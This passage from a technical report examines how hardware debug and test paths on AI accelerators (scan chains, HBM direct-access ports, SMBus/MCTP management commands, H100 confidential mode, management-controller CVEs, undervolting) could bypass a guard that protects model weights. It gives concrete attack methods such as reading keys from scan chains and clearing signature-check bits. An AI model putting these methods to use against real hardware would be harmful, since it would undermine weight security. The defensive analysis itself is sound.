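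NVIDIA has taken some steps against the use of old firmware. Nertney lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode should resist. He also describes a separate microcontroller, introduced with the Ampere generation, that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked a firmware version. A guard could also use attestation to avoid sending data to an accelerator with outdated firmware, but this would not protect against errors NVIDIA has not yet found.

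## Scan chains and manufacturing test modes

Factories use scan chains to test chips for manufacturing faults. Many chips control these chains through the JTAG port. A scan chain can expose almost every bit that the logic stores, whereas a debugger can read only the registers and addresses that the designers chose to expose.

### How a scan test works

A digital chip consists largely of gates, which compute, and flip-flops, which each hold one bit from one clock cycle to the next. A manufacturing fault might leave a gate's output stuck at 0. The test equipment connects only to the chip's pins, and the faulty gate may be many flip-flops away from the nearest pin. Getting the inputs that expose the fault to that gate could take thousands of cycles, and the wrong result might never reach a pin.

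To solve this, designers give each flip-flop a second input that comes from the flip-flop before it. In normal mode, the flip-flops take their values from the gates. In test mode, they form a chain, and each clock cycle moves every bit one place along.

In an example chain of four flip-flops, A to D, bits enter at A and leave at D. In normal mode, the gates compute new values on every cycle. A becomes A XOR B (1 if the two differ), B becomes B AND C, C becomes C OR D, and D becomes NOT A. To load 1011, the tester shifts those bits in, last one first. It then switches the chain to normal mode for one cycle, and the flip-flops capture the gates' outputs.

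| Step | Bit sent in | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Capture | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The tester switches the chip back to test mode and shifts the result out, starting with D, so a good chip returns 0, 1, 0, 1. If the OR gate were stuck at 0, C would capture a 0 and the chip would return 0, 0, 0, 1. The tester shifts the next pattern in while the results come out, so each pattern takes five cycles.

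A large chip has too many flip-flops for one chain, so designers split them into many shorter chains and add compression circuits. These circuits spread a small amount of test data across all the chains and condense the results into a short summary.

### Reading a key and changing a control bit

The same steps can expose secrets if someone runs them on a working chip. Suppose the chip has been running normally and the four flip-flops hold part of a key, 1100. An attacker switches to test mode and shifts four times, without needing the capture step. The chip returns 0, 0, 1, 1, which are those key bits in reverse order, starting with flip-flop D.

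Suppose instead that C holds a bit that is set to 1 to turn signature checks on. The attacker shifts all four bits out, shifts the same values back in with C changed to 0, and returns the chip to normal mode. The chip then runs without signature checks until something rewrites C. This works only if the bit is in the chain and the chip can return to normal mode without a reset.

An attacker can't use a scan chain to shift a program or a set of weights directly into caches or HBM, because their dense memory cells have no scan connection. But the flip-flops that feed an on-chip memory are often in a chain, so an attacker could set the address, the data and the write signal to write one word per test cycle. This is a poor way to load weights, but an attacker might need only a few hundred words of firmware.

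### The first attacks on cipher hardware

Keeping key registers out of the scan chain doesn't protect the key by itself, as early research showed. In *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations*, Yang, Wu and Karri (2004) simulated an attack on a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard. They worked out which positions in the scan output held the cipher's intermediate results, then recovered the first-round key with only three chosen inputs.

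A year later, *Secure Scan*, by Yang, Wu and Karri, described an attack on AES, the cipher that encrypted links use today. In its first clock cycle, the circuit they studied mixes the input with one round key, scrambles it, mixes in a second round key and stores the 128-bit result. The scan chain included this result but not the keys. They assumed that the attacker could choose the inputs and switch freely between normal and test mode, and knew the circuit but not the order of bits in the chain.

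Changing one byte of the input affects only 32 of the 128 stored bits, so the attacker can find those 32 by comparing scan outputs. This took six inputs on average for each group of 32, or 24 for the whole register.

To find the key, the attacker uses two inputs that differ only in the last bit of one byte. Call the scrambled values e₁ and e₂, the second round key K, and the stored results f₁ and f₂. Then

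f₁ XOR f₂ = (e₁ XOR K) XOR (e₂ XOR K) = e₁ XOR e₂,

so K cancels out. The attacker counts the 1s in this difference, and the count is the same whatever order the bits are in. Most counts fit several possible values inside the cipher, but four of them each fit only one pair of values. When one of those turns up, the attacker compares the pair with the known input and gets a byte of the key. This took 32 attempts on average, or 512 for all 16 bytes, which brings the total to 544. The researchers counted each pair as one input. Counting both gives 1,048, which is still very little work.

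Pirates had already used a cruder method on satellite TV receivers. According to Yang and colleagues, several models let anyone read the secret decryption key directly through the JTAG port.

The AES result came from a standalone cipher circuit. The researchers expected other circuits around the cipher to make the attack harder but still feasible. On an encrypted link, the attacker would also have less control over the cipher's input, because AES-GCM feeds the cipher a counter instead of the data. The figure of 544 is therefore a poor guide to how much work an H100 would take, but the experiment shows that leaving the key out of the scan chain isn't enough to protect it if the chain contains results computed from the key.

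### Defences that keep secrets out of test mode

Test engineers and security researchers disagreed early on about how serious this was. Design & Reuse's 2004 article *Scan design called portal for hackers* reports that the test specialist Erik Jan Marinissen was optimistic, arguing that proper control of a chip's life cycle would keep test features off while the chip was using secrets. Karri was much more pessimistic.

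The simplest defence is to disconnect the chains permanently after the factory test, such as by blowing a fuse. But the manufacturer then can't use them to diagnose a chip that fails in a data centre. Many designs therefore close test modes through a life-cycle state and leave the manufacturer a way to reopen them for repair. A chip can also test itself without an external chain. Yang and colleagues judged self-testing more secure, but said it needed more circuitry and caught fewer faults.

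Another common defence is to reset the chip whenever it switches between normal and test mode, which erases the intermediate results. Researchers later avoided the reset by staying in test mode throughout. They loaded a chosen value into the cipher through the chain, let the cipher run during the capture step and shifted out the result. The method also worked on an AES circuit with test compression, but it only works if the cipher uses its real key in test mode.

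The *Secure Scan* design removes that condition. It places a "mirror" register between the stored key and the cipher. In test mode, this register holds only test values, so the cipher never receives the real key. When the chip enters secure mode, the real key loads and scanning stops. The chip can return to test mode only after it is powered off, which also clears the working registers. In three of the four AES circuits tested, the design added 412 gates, between 0.15% and 1.34% of the circuit. The fourth, which needed several round keys at once, grew by 1.64%.

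The researchers noted that an attacker could reopen the chain by inducing a fault in the signals that block scanning, so they suggested putting several blocking stages in a row. A guard would face another problem, because the design clears secrets when the chip enters test mode but lets it switch to secure mode at any time without a reset. Clearing secrets protects a key, but it would not stop someone from planting a false control bit in test mode and then entering secure mode with the bit in place. An accelerator would need a reset both when entering and when leaving test mode.

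### Locks and scrambling

Other designers left secrets in the chain and tried to make the scan output unreadable. Most of these schemes have done badly.

"Flipped scan" put inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, at secret places in the chain. An attacker can find them by resetting every flip-flop to 0 and shifting the bits out. In the four-bit example, an inverter between B and C would flip the bits from B and A but not those from D and C. The output would be 0, 0, 1, 1, and the change from 0 to 1 gives the inverter's position.

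*High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022), a tutorial, concludes that attackers will eventually break any scheme that only reorders the scan chain's bits. It also describes R-DFS, a locking design that used secure cells to control the chain, and the "shift-and-leak" attack that defeated it.

Designers then tried inverting bits in a changing pattern, which a small circuit called a linear feedback shift register generates from a secret key. *ScanSAT* (2019) attacked both fixed and changing locks by expressing them as logic problems for a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. *GF-Flush* (2021) found the key more directly, by solving linear equations. Every bit the register produces is the XOR of some of the key's bits, so if an attacker sends known values through the chain, each output bit gives one linear equation in the unknown key. A 128-bit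 key needs 128 independent equations, which a computer can solve easily. The attack also worked against a newer design with a second, "shadow" chain, and its running time stayed manageable when the chip compressed its test results.

These locks are all vulnerable to an attacker who can query the chip as often as they like and compare each output with its input. An accelerator's owner can do both.

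Recent advice favours stronger cryptography or keeping secrets away from the test circuits. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* suggests encrypting scan data before it leaves the chip and using separate keys for testing and normal operation. UNSW's *Week 3*, lecture notes from a 2026 course, still presents the mirror-key design as a solution and warns that attackers can bypass or brute-force some test locks. Encrypting scan data would stop an owner from reading the chip through its scan chains, but whoever held the decryption key, usually the manufacturer, still could.

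NVIDIA's statement about confidential mode covers JTAG access but doesn't mention scan. If JTAG is the only way to control the H100's scan chains, blocking JTAG access also prevents control of the chains.

### The two test ports on high-bandwidth memory

Scan chains on the accelerator die can't reach most of the weights, because they are stored in the HBM stacks next to the die. Those stacks have their own test ports.

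JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), the industry standard for the HBM2 generation, defines two test interfaces. The accelerator die controls one, which follows the general standard IEEE 1500. The other is a direct access port, which lets the memory's manufacturer reach the stack "independent of the host", meaning without the accelerator.

The IEEE 1500 port is a slow serial connection. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that the port uses JTAG's instruction and data registers but not the control logic that steers them, so the accelerator die must supply the control signals. The port's standard instructions check the connections between the dies, start the memory's self-test, replace faulty cells with spares, read the temperature, and read or change the memory's operating settings. Some work while the memory is in normal use. According to Cadence,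 a maker of chip-design software, every generation of HBM up to HBM3 has had this port.

None of the standard instructions directly returns the contents of memory, but the standard reserves half of the instruction codes for manufacturers' own functions. The port runs at up to 50 MHz and has a separate output for each of the stack's eight channels, so it can carry up to 50 MB per second. If one of the manufacturer's instructions returned stored data, the port could read out an 8 GB stack in 160 seconds. Someone would still need a way to get the data out of the accelerator die, where it would arrive.

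### Reading memory without the accelerator die

The direct access port avoids that last step. *Apparatuses and methods for direct access hybrid testing* (2023), a patent from the memory maker Micron, describes contacts on the underside of the package that connect through its base layers to the bottom die of the memory stack. A tester can use these contacts to write patterns into the memory cells and check the data they return, without involving the processor. The patent doesn't establish which products have such contacts.

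Synopsys' *Ensuring Testability of an Ultra Large Scale HBM-Based Multi-Die SoC* describes a chip for AI and high-performance computing that Socionext built with four HBM stacks. After Socionext has assembled the package, the memory's manufacturer can still test and diagnose the memory cells through the memory's direct access port. This is a supplier's account of a successful project, and it covers fault-finding but not security.

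Packaging does block the more obvious approach of tapping the memory's ordinary data connections. Each stack in the Socionext chip has about 1,700 signal connections to the main die, all inside the package and out of reach of test equipment. The contacts in JEDEC's standard are only 55 micrometres apart and sit underneath the dies. An owner also cannot remove an HBM stack and read it elsewhere, as they might with an ordinary memory module. Micron points out that DRAM, the type of memory in these stacks, needs constant power and that removing a device disturbs its contents.

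The direct access contacts are easier to reach, but an owner would still face obstacles. The package designer decides whether to bring the contacts out, and the standard lets them bring out only some. If the circuit board doesn't connect to them, the owner would have to remove the package, mount it on a custom board, then load the weights and run the machine there. The port would also have to return stored data, not just a list of faulty cells, and what it can do varies by manufacturer.

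The accelerator can also lock the port. In JEDEC's standard, a setting disables direct access until the memory loses power, and neither a reset nor a command through the IEEE 1500 port can undo it. Cutting the power to remove the lock also destroys the data in DRAM, apart from any traces that briefly survive. But the lock helps only if the accelerator's firmware sets it before any weights arrive. Otherwise, an owner might use the port to write weights into memory after the guard has started its log at zero. A guard could request the state of this lock in the accelerator's attestation report.

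None of these documents shows anyone reading weights out of a shipped accelerator in this way, so the risk is plausible but undemonstrated. Newer memory hasn't removed the risk. *Are You Ready For HBM4?*, a Synopsys article published in Semiconductor Engineering shortly before JEDEC finished the HBM4 standard, describes HBM stacks as typically having direct access ports and a test engine from the memory manufacturer in the bottom die.

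### Test access through stacked dies

Chips that stack several dies need a way to test the upper ones, which may have no contact with the package. IEEE 1838 is a standard for this. Slides from the group that was writing it (IEEE, 2016) set out the main requirements. Each die has its own versions of JTAG's identity, bypass and boundary-scan registers, and the serial test signals pass vertically from one die to the next.

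If the upper dies have no other external contacts, closing the test port on the bottom die blocks test access to the whole stack. This can fail with HBM, because its direct access contacts provide a second way in. An open port on the bottom die can expose every die above it that lacks its own lock. Dies in one stack may come from different companies, so a guard designer would need to know how each company protects its part.

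### Testing chips after sale

A chip can pass its factory test and develop a fault years later. Some faults cause silent data errors, in which the chip produces a wrong answer without reporting an error. Data-centre operators therefore want to repeat some factory tests on machines already in service, which requires part of the test circuitry to remain usable.

Intel's In-Field Scan does this on some of its Xeon server processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan*, Intel supplies the tests as files for each processor model. A driver gives the processor a set of hashes (short fingerprints of the test data), then loads the tests into a reserved area of memory. The core stops its ordinary work for up to 200 milliseconds while the test runs. The operator gets a result of pass, fail or untested, with an error code. Intel says the frequency of testing should depend on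 the processor's age, its expected failure rate and how many silent errors the customer can tolerate.

This is much safer than an open scan chain because the processor compares the results internally and the user never sees the contents of the flip-flops. But the safety depends on who can write the tests. A hash shows only that a test matches the list, so the processor must also verify that the list came from Intel. An attacker who could write tests could check a key one bit at a time if the key was still in the chain during the test. At 200 milliseconds per test, the pass or fail results would reveal a 128-bit key in about 26 seconds.

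In-Field Scan runs on CPUs, but suppliers offer similar functions for accelerators. The Socionext project included plans for test and repair in the field, and Synopsys says the results can go back to the companies that made the parts. The Semiconductor Engineering article recommends a programmable test engine for HBM that customers can run during a machine's working life. The engine would report the row and column of each fault.

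Such an engine normally writes a known pattern to memory and then reads it back, which destroys the stored data. But if a user could program it to skip the writing and compare the memory with all zeros, each reported "fault" would be a stored 1, and the fault report would be a copy of the data. A guard could reduce this risk by allowing only approved test programs and requiring the accelerator to clear its memory before each test.

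### Test data on the PCIe pins

Testing through JTAG is slow, and large chips need a lot of test data. Designers can use the PCIe pins instead, which are fast and already present on the board. The test would then use wires that the guard monitors, but it could still bypass the encryption, depending on where the test circuits join the link.

In one arrangement, test data travels as ordinary PCIe traffic and is encrypted like the rest. The accelerator decrypts it and passes it to a test controller inside the chip. A guard at the end of the encrypted link can read the test commands and refuse them. But if the encryption runs from the host to the accelerator and the guard sits between them without the key, it can't tell a scan test from a batch of training data.

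The other arrangement turns the PCIe pins into a raw test port. The signals branch off before they reach the encryption engine, so test patterns go in and results come out as plaintext. This bypasses the encryption, but not necessarily the guard. A guard that receives every message, checks it and sends it on would reject raw test signals because they would fail authentication. A device that only listens to the wires would record the signals but not stop them. The enclosure would have to protect the wiring between the guard and the accelerator, as it does for ordinary traffic.

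The raw arrangement also needs a signal to switch the pins into test mode. If that signal comes through JTAG, a separate pin or a management bus, it won't pass through the guard. The guard might detect only that the normal link has gone down, which also happens during an ordinary restart. It could treat every loss of the link as a possible test and send no data until the accelerator has reset, cleared its memory and produced a new attestation report.

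## SMBus and I2C commands to the accelerator

Operators use SMBus and I2C to monitor and control an accelerator even when its host is switched off or has crashed. A debug port can connect directly to a chip's internal bus, but a request over SMBus or I2C normally goes to firmware on a small control processor. That firmware accepts a fixed list of commands, so unless it has a flaw, someone using SMBus or I2C can do only what those commands allow.

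### From the network to the accelerator

Suppose an operator wants to lower the power limit of one GPU on an eight-GPU baseboard. The request takes several steps to reach the GPU:

1. The operator sends it over the management network to the server's BMC, usually in Redfish, a standard format for managing servers through web requests.
2. The BMC checks the operator's login and passes the request to the HMC on the baseboard.
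3. Software on the HMC translates the request into a command that the GPU's firmware recognises.
4. The HMC addresses the command to the right GPU and sends it over the management bus.
5. The GPU's firmware looks up the command, changes the limit and returns a result.

*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, sets out this arrangement for boards that carry several accelerators. It is a draft specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs.

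NVIDIA's *nsmd*, a program for management controllers, finds NVIDIA devices on the bus, collects their readings and passes them to the software that answers Redfish requests. An operator who asks for a temperature may therefore get a value that the controller collected before the request.

The login in step 2 keeps out strangers but not the machine's owner, who has the password. An owner who can reach the bus wires can also skip the first three steps and send commands directly to the accelerator. On a plug-in card, those wires run through the PCIe slot. Graphcore's *Introduction* to its card's management interface explains that the standard PCIe card connector includes an SMBus, which the server can use to read information from the card. A guard that covered only the PCIe data lanes would leave the SMBus wires in the same slot unprotected.

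### MCTP, SPDM and PLDM

Simple cards accept numbered commands straight from the bus. Newer designs put three protocols on top of it, all from the standards body DMTF.

The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries messages between controllers over different kinds of bus. The BMC gives each device an address. A device on two buses can act as a bridge and forward messages between them, so an accelerator with no external management wire of its own may still be reachable through a neighbouring chip. Possible neighbours include NVIDIA's sixth-generation NVLink chip and its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network adapters, which all use MCTP according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

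The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets a controller request attestation from the accelerator. Blocker and colleagues list the SPDM commands that every accelerator should support, all of which concern the accelerator's identity and firmware or the exchange of messages. None of them requires the controller to prove its identity to the accelerator. SPDM has optional functions for this, but an accelerator that supports only the listed commands could not distinguish a genuine BMC from a laptop attached to the wires.

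The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) divides management tasks into numbered types. Type 0 reports which functions a device supports, type 2 reads sensors and changes settings, and type 5 updates firmware. Blocker and colleagues expect a later type to transfer debug logs and the large data sets engineers use to investigate faults.

Their minimum set of controls consists of a power cap, a reset and a reset to default settings. The first two can slow or interrupt a computation but can't load code or return the contents of memory. The third is harder to judge because its effect depends on which settings it covers. It could disable a protection if it restored an unsafe default for a setting that the guard relied on. Vendors can also add their own messages, and the standard doesn't limit what those messages do.

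The management bus also starts early. Blocker and colleagues want each device to be ready for management within 60 seconds of power-on, and the BMC has typically found all the devices before the host's operating system starts. A guard that waited for the first PCIe traffic would miss any earlier activity on the management bus.

### The commands on Graphcore's C600

Graphcore, a British chip company, has published the full SMBus command list for its C600 accelerator card. The card's processor, which Graphcore calls an IPU, has 1,472 cores and contains all 900 MB of the card's memory, according to Graphcore's *Overview*. A separate microcontroller on the card, the IPU control unit, handles power-up, PCIe configuration and temperature control. It communicates with the host over SMBus and PCIe.

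According to Graphcore's *SMBus features*, the bus runs at up to 100 kHz, and one block transfer carries at most 32 bytes of data. The card can answer requests but can't start an exchange. It supports an error-checking code, which detects bits that change in transit but doesn't stop forged commands, because calculating the code requires no secret.

Graphcore's *C600 register map* lists 26 commands. The table sorts them by what they do.

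| Group | Commands | Load code? | Read out data? | Disable protections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware versions | 10 | No | Only fixed details of the card | No |
| Status, errors and logs | 7 | No | Error registers and log messages | No |
| Temperature, power and clock readings | 7 | No | Only sensor readings and limits | No |
| Clock and power limits | 2 | No | Only the current limits | No, but they change how fast the chip runs |

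A few commands in the second group also write to the card, but only to prepare the next log entry for reading or to mark old errors as read. The clock limit can't exceed the system's default maximum. The temperature thresholds are read-only, so these commands can't switch off overheating protection.

No command returns the contents of the IPU's memory, so the weights are safe from this interface. If such a command existed, the slow bus would give little protection, because copying all 900 MB would take only about 26 hours. Each 32-byte block takes about 3.3 milliseconds to send, including about five extra bytes for addressing, length and error checking.

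Even harmless readings can carry data if someone controls the program on the chip. The program could alternate between heavy and light work, and an observer could use SMBus to read the resulting changes in the card's power consumption. The card averages that reading over one second, so a simple on-off signal might carry about one bit per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes to send, and 900 MB would take about 228 years. The guard would first have to approve the program, so this is mainly a way for an approved job to leak small secrets.

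### How firmware changes the list

The control unit's firmware can do much more than the SMBus commands expose. It can cut the IPU's clock speed or remove its power if the chip gets too hot, according to Graphcore's *Thermal protection*. Graphcore's *C600 ICU firmware changelog* shows that version 2.6.1 enabled writing to the card's fuses. No SMBus command gives access to that function, but new firmware could add such a command.

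Graphcore extended the list of commands in version 2.6.7, adding ones to read the control unit's log and to set the power limit. Version 2.7.0 restricted that limit to the range the hardware supports. A guard designer who approved the original list would have to check it again after each update.

Version 2.7.0 also enabled the card's second PCIe interface. This is an ordinary data link, but if someone had designed a guard for the C600 when only one interface worked, the firmware update would have opened a route past it.

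Graphcore's update script for the control unit runs over PCIe, so a guard on that link could see the new firmware arrive. The changelog does not specify whether the control unit checks a signature before accepting the firmware. It also mentions a USB version string for products with this generation of IPU, and the card's error records have a category for errors logged through a "development interface". Neither shows what someone could do through USB or the development interface.

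Other cards accept firmware over SMBus. *I2C/SMBus Commands*, from Xilinx (now part of AMD), lists the basic commands for Alveo accelerator cards. Most of them read sensors, and one resets the main chip. But Xilinx's *PMCI Support* states that one Alveo model, the MA35D, can receive a complete firmware image over SMBus through PLDM type 5. The MA35D is a video-processing card, so it is not direct evidence about AI accelerators, but it does show that a 100 kHz management bus can be a practical route for loading code.

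### What NVIDIA has published about its commands

NVIDIA has a detailed specification for out-of-band management of its eight-GPU Hopper baseboard, but NVIDIA's *Collateral References* gives only its document number on NVOnline, the company's partner portal. The best public evidence is the open-source code that NVIDIA supplies for management controllers.

One source file from NVIDIA (2023) defines 49 commands in a group for power, temperature and related functions. Most of them read sensors, error counts or activity levels. Others set clock and power limits, turn memory error correction on or off, or divide a GPU into several smaller ones. The memory commands report how much memory is in use and how many faults the GPU has found. None of the 49 commands returns the data stored in memory or loads code into the GPU.

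Error correction is meant for reliability, but switching it off could help an attacker who is trying to flip bits in memory, because fewer of the resulting errors would be corrected. The source file does not show whether a GPU in confidential mode accepts the command to switch it off.

If the software is built with an optional part of the same file, a management controller can read, erase and write the flash memory of Grace, NVIDIA's server CPU. Someone with access to this function could change what the CPU loads at its next start, unless a signature check rejects the change.

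These 49 commands are one of several numbered groups, so they are not a full list of what the bus can do. They are also still changing. In January 2026 NVIDIA added code to OpenBMC, a widely used open-source system for management controllers, that reads a GPU's default boost clock through a vendor-defined MCTP message.

The second question, about reading out data, is harder to answer because of NVIDIA's diagnostic tools. The *Appendix* to NVIDIA's guide for one such tool, nvdebug, lists everything the tool can collect through a BMC or HMC. The list includes a "debug dump" and a "diagnostic dump" from each GPU on an HGX baseboard, but not their contents. The dumps might hold only error registers and firmware logs, or might include parts of working memory.

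The expected files are too small to hold a full copy of GPU memory. NVIDIA estimates that the larger of two collection levels produces 280 to 290 MB of uncompressed logs on an HGX baseboard, while eight H100s with 80 GB each hold 640 GB. If the estimate includes the GPU dumps, the whole collection is less than 0.05% of the size of the GPUs' memory, which is still more than large enough to contain a key.

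NVIDIA treats the management path as dangerous to tenants. Nertney writes that a technician who logs in to a BMC can reach everything in the server, including GPU firmware updates and performance counters, and that this access could be "catastrophic" in the wrong hands. In confidential mode, the H100 blocks every management path that might reach a tenant's data and limits the rest to anonymous information about the card's health.

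Nertney does not list the blocked paths. The owner of a guarded accelerator would have a strong reason to find out whether some management commands can reach a tenant's data when the mode is off, or whether NVIDIA blocked these paths as a precaution, but the wording is consistent with both.

### Updating firmware through the management controller

In a PLDM type 5 update, the management controller queries a device for its firmware versions, then sends it a new image. PLDM standardises the delivery, but the device's own checks determine whether it will run the image. NVIDIA engineers have extended the open-source update software to cover devices that don't use PLDM and to install updates in stages, according to Joseph (2024). The same software can deliver debug tokens, which are signed credentials for unlocking debug functions.

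GPU updates must carry NVIDIA's signature to run. Nertney states that NVIDIA writes and signs all firmware and microcode on the H100 and that the GPU verifies it before running it. After the GPU loads the firmware, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. The white paper describes the signature check as part of the GPU's normal start-up, so an owner shouldn't be able to avoid it by turning confidential mode off.

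An owner who controls the BMC can therefore choose among versions that NVIDIA has signed and not revoked, but can't install their own. The signing requirement is a much stronger barrier than the BMC password, because the owner doesn't hold the signing key.

It doesn't fully answer the first question, though, because signed firmware that arrives over SMBus still bypasses the guard. The guard would not detect the update as it happened and would have to rely on the GPU's attestation report afterwards. A government that did not trust NVIDIA would want the guard, or its own inspectors, to approve each version before the GPU could run it.

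The signature check that Nertney describes also covers only firmware on the GPU. The BMC, the HMC and the other microcontrollers around the GPU run their own firmware, with its own update rules.

### Choosing the H100's confidential mode

The H100 stores its mode setting in an EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip that keeps its contents without power. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, explains that the host and the BMC both change the mode by writing to this chip, which the BMC does over SMBus.

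The change takes effect at the next reset, when firmware erases the GPU's memory, session keys and other temporary secrets, regardless of the old and new modes. The firmware then sets up the firewalls that the new mode requires before opening the PCIe connection. In confidential mode, the GPU also locks when a tenant's driver shuts down and stays locked until the next reset, so a second driver can't take over what the first one left behind.

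This sequence protects a tenant from a dishonest host. Suppose a host writes "off" to the EEPROM while a tenant's model is running. The GPU stays in confidential mode at first. If the host then forces a reset, the tenant loses the job, but the model is erased before the host can read it. When the tenant reconnects and requests an attestation report, it shows that the mode is off, so the tenant sends nothing.

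An owner who is also the user can follow the same steps to get a working machine without the protections. They write "off", reset the GPU and load their own model. The erasure matters little if they have a saved copy. NVIDIA designed the H100 this way so that a cloud company can rent the same GPU to customers who want confidential mode and customers who don't. Neither account of the process mentions a password or signed permission for changing the mode.

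A guard that required an attestation report before passing data would get the same protection as a tenant. If the owner changed the setting during a job, the change would not affect the GPU until a reset, which would erase everything the guard had let in. But the guard would have to detect each reset and request a new report. If it checked only once a day, the owner could switch modes after the check and run unprotected jobs until the next one.

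The rest of the defence would have to come from outside the mode, because the BMC, the host or a device attached to the board can select "off" for the next start as long as the owner can write to the EEPROM. Turning the mode off removes its restrictions on management commands as well as on JTAG.

Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a tenant is doing. DevTools mode re-enables them. Nertney writes that DevTools mode keeps the encryption and bounce buffers on, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that its protections are off.

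Both descriptions could be accurate if "protections" in the talk means the firewalls. The driver would then still encrypt what it sends, but the chip would no longer stop the host from reaching the GPU's memory another way. If the white paper is right that the firewalls stay on, DevTools exposes much less. The talk dates from March 2023 and the white paper from July, so NVIDIA may also have changed the design in between.

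Because of this disagreement, it is unclear whether the BMC still gets only basic health information over the management bus in DevTools mode. One command group in NVIDIA's open-source code can request GPU performance metrics out-of-band. In a mode that turns the performance counters on, those metrics might give the owner a detailed record of a job's activity, but not its weights.

### CVE-2024-0114 in the Hopper baseboard controller

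Management controllers also have security flaws. NVIDIA lists a security bulletin dated 4 March 2025, rated "High" in severity, for the HMC on its eight-GPU Hopper baseboard. It covers two flaws, CVE-2024-0114 and CVE-2024-0141, the first of which is in the HMC.

NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) explains that someone with administrator access to the server's BMC might also gain administrator access to the HMC, and might then run code, read or change data, or stop the system from working. NVIDIA classified the underlying weakness as the exposure of an internal part of the system at an unsafe level of debug access.

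The flaw affected baseboard firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) reports that NVIDIA released updates for both flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) gives a score of 8.1 out of 10, with high impact on integrity and availability but low impact on confidentiality.

An owner already controls the BMC. With administrator access to the HMC as well, they could replace the software that translates requests into GPU commands and send any command the bus allows, including some that NVIDIA's software would never send. This flaw would have defeated the filter in any guard design that relied on the HMC to block dangerous commands.

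The public record doesn't show that an attacker ran unsigned code on a GPU or read HBM, and the "code execution" listed in it could be confined to the HMC. The score indicates that the effects can extend beyond the vulnerable component, but the record doesn't identify which other parts they could reach. Commands from a compromised HMC would still have to get through the GPU's firmware, its signature checks and, if enabled, confidential mode.

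### CVE-2025-33242 in the B300 microcontroller

The second case is a flaw in a microcontroller on NVIDIA's B300 systems, which belong to the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), dated 24 March, announced a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-33242. NIST's *CVE-2025-33242 Detail* (2026) places it in the "CX8 MCU" and describes how it could let an attacker modify unsupported "registries", presumably meaning registers, and put the device into a bad state, possibly altering data and causing a loss of service.

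GCVE (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 and lists no impact on confidentiality, although its official category, "Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks", sounds more serious. Exploiting it is difficult and requires high privileges. It affected versions up to 1.0 on HGX and DGX B300 systems, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.4. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it reviewed the flaw in March 2026.

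"CX8" probably refers to ConnectX-8, NVIDIA's network adapter. If so, the flaw is in a part that supports the network connection, and the record contains no evidence of a route from there to the GPU's memory. The flaw may matter more to a guard inside the network card, the retrofit that Petrie and Aarne prefer. Such a guard would depend on the network hardware's locks, and this category of weakness concerns debug functions that override locks. The public description is too short to show whether this flaw could have affected a guard.

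### Faster management buses

The earlier estimate of 83 days to copy 80 GB assumed an SMBus at 100 kHz, but newer boards have faster options. Blocker and colleagues allow accelerators to use I3C, a successor to I2C that also needs only two wires. Its basic mode runs at up to 12.5 MHz. At that speed and nine clock cycles per byte, the same copy would take 16 hours. DMTF has also defined a way to carry MCTP over USB. At USB 2.0's top signalling rate of 480 Mbit/s, 80 GB would take at least 22 minutes.

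These figures apply only if the firmware has a command that returns memory, and no public document shows that NVIDIA's does. A faster bus makes such a command more dangerous if one exists or is added later. It also makes larger debug dumps practical, which gives engineers a reason to include more data in them.

MCTP can also run over PCIe. A guard on that link would then see the management messages and could block them if it could tell them apart from other traffic. However, the PCIe route works only while the host is fully powered on. Cisco, which uses this route in some servers, notes that management software typically falls back to slower buses such as I2C when the host is off. If the guard blocked the PCIe route, an owner could try sending the same messages over I2C.

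## Management buses that set voltage and describe memory

Someone with access to a management bus can affect a chip without sending it any commands. The bus often reaches the regulator that supplies the chip's voltage. On ordinary memory modules, it also reaches a small chip that stores the module's size and speed. Changing the voltage or the stored data changes the conditions the processor works under, so a list of the commands an accelerator's firmware accepts doesn't cover everything someone can do over its management bus.

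### Why a wrong voltage gives a wrong answer

A processor's gates need a moment to settle after their inputs change, and they settle more slowly at lower voltages. They must settle before the next clock tick, when the flip-flops store whatever the gates are outputting. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, explains that a processor therefore works correctly only within a certain voltage range at each clock frequency.

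A 2 GHz clock has a cycle of 0.5 nanoseconds. Suppose that at normal voltage a multiplication takes 0.45 nanoseconds and an addition takes 0.30. If a voltage drop makes every gate 20% slower, the addition takes 0.36 nanoseconds and still works, but the multiplication takes 0.54. The cycle ends before the multiplication does, so the flip-flops store an unfinished result and the processor continues with a wrong number. A deeper drop makes so many operations fail that the machine crashes, so an attacker has to find the narrow range of voltages that causes errors without a crash. Setting the voltage too high can destroy the chip.

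A fault can defeat a security check even when the checking code has no bug. Before running new firmware, a chip might compare a fingerprint of the signing key with a stored value and stop if they differ. If a fault corrupts the comparison or makes the processor skip the instruction to stop, the firmware runs anyway.

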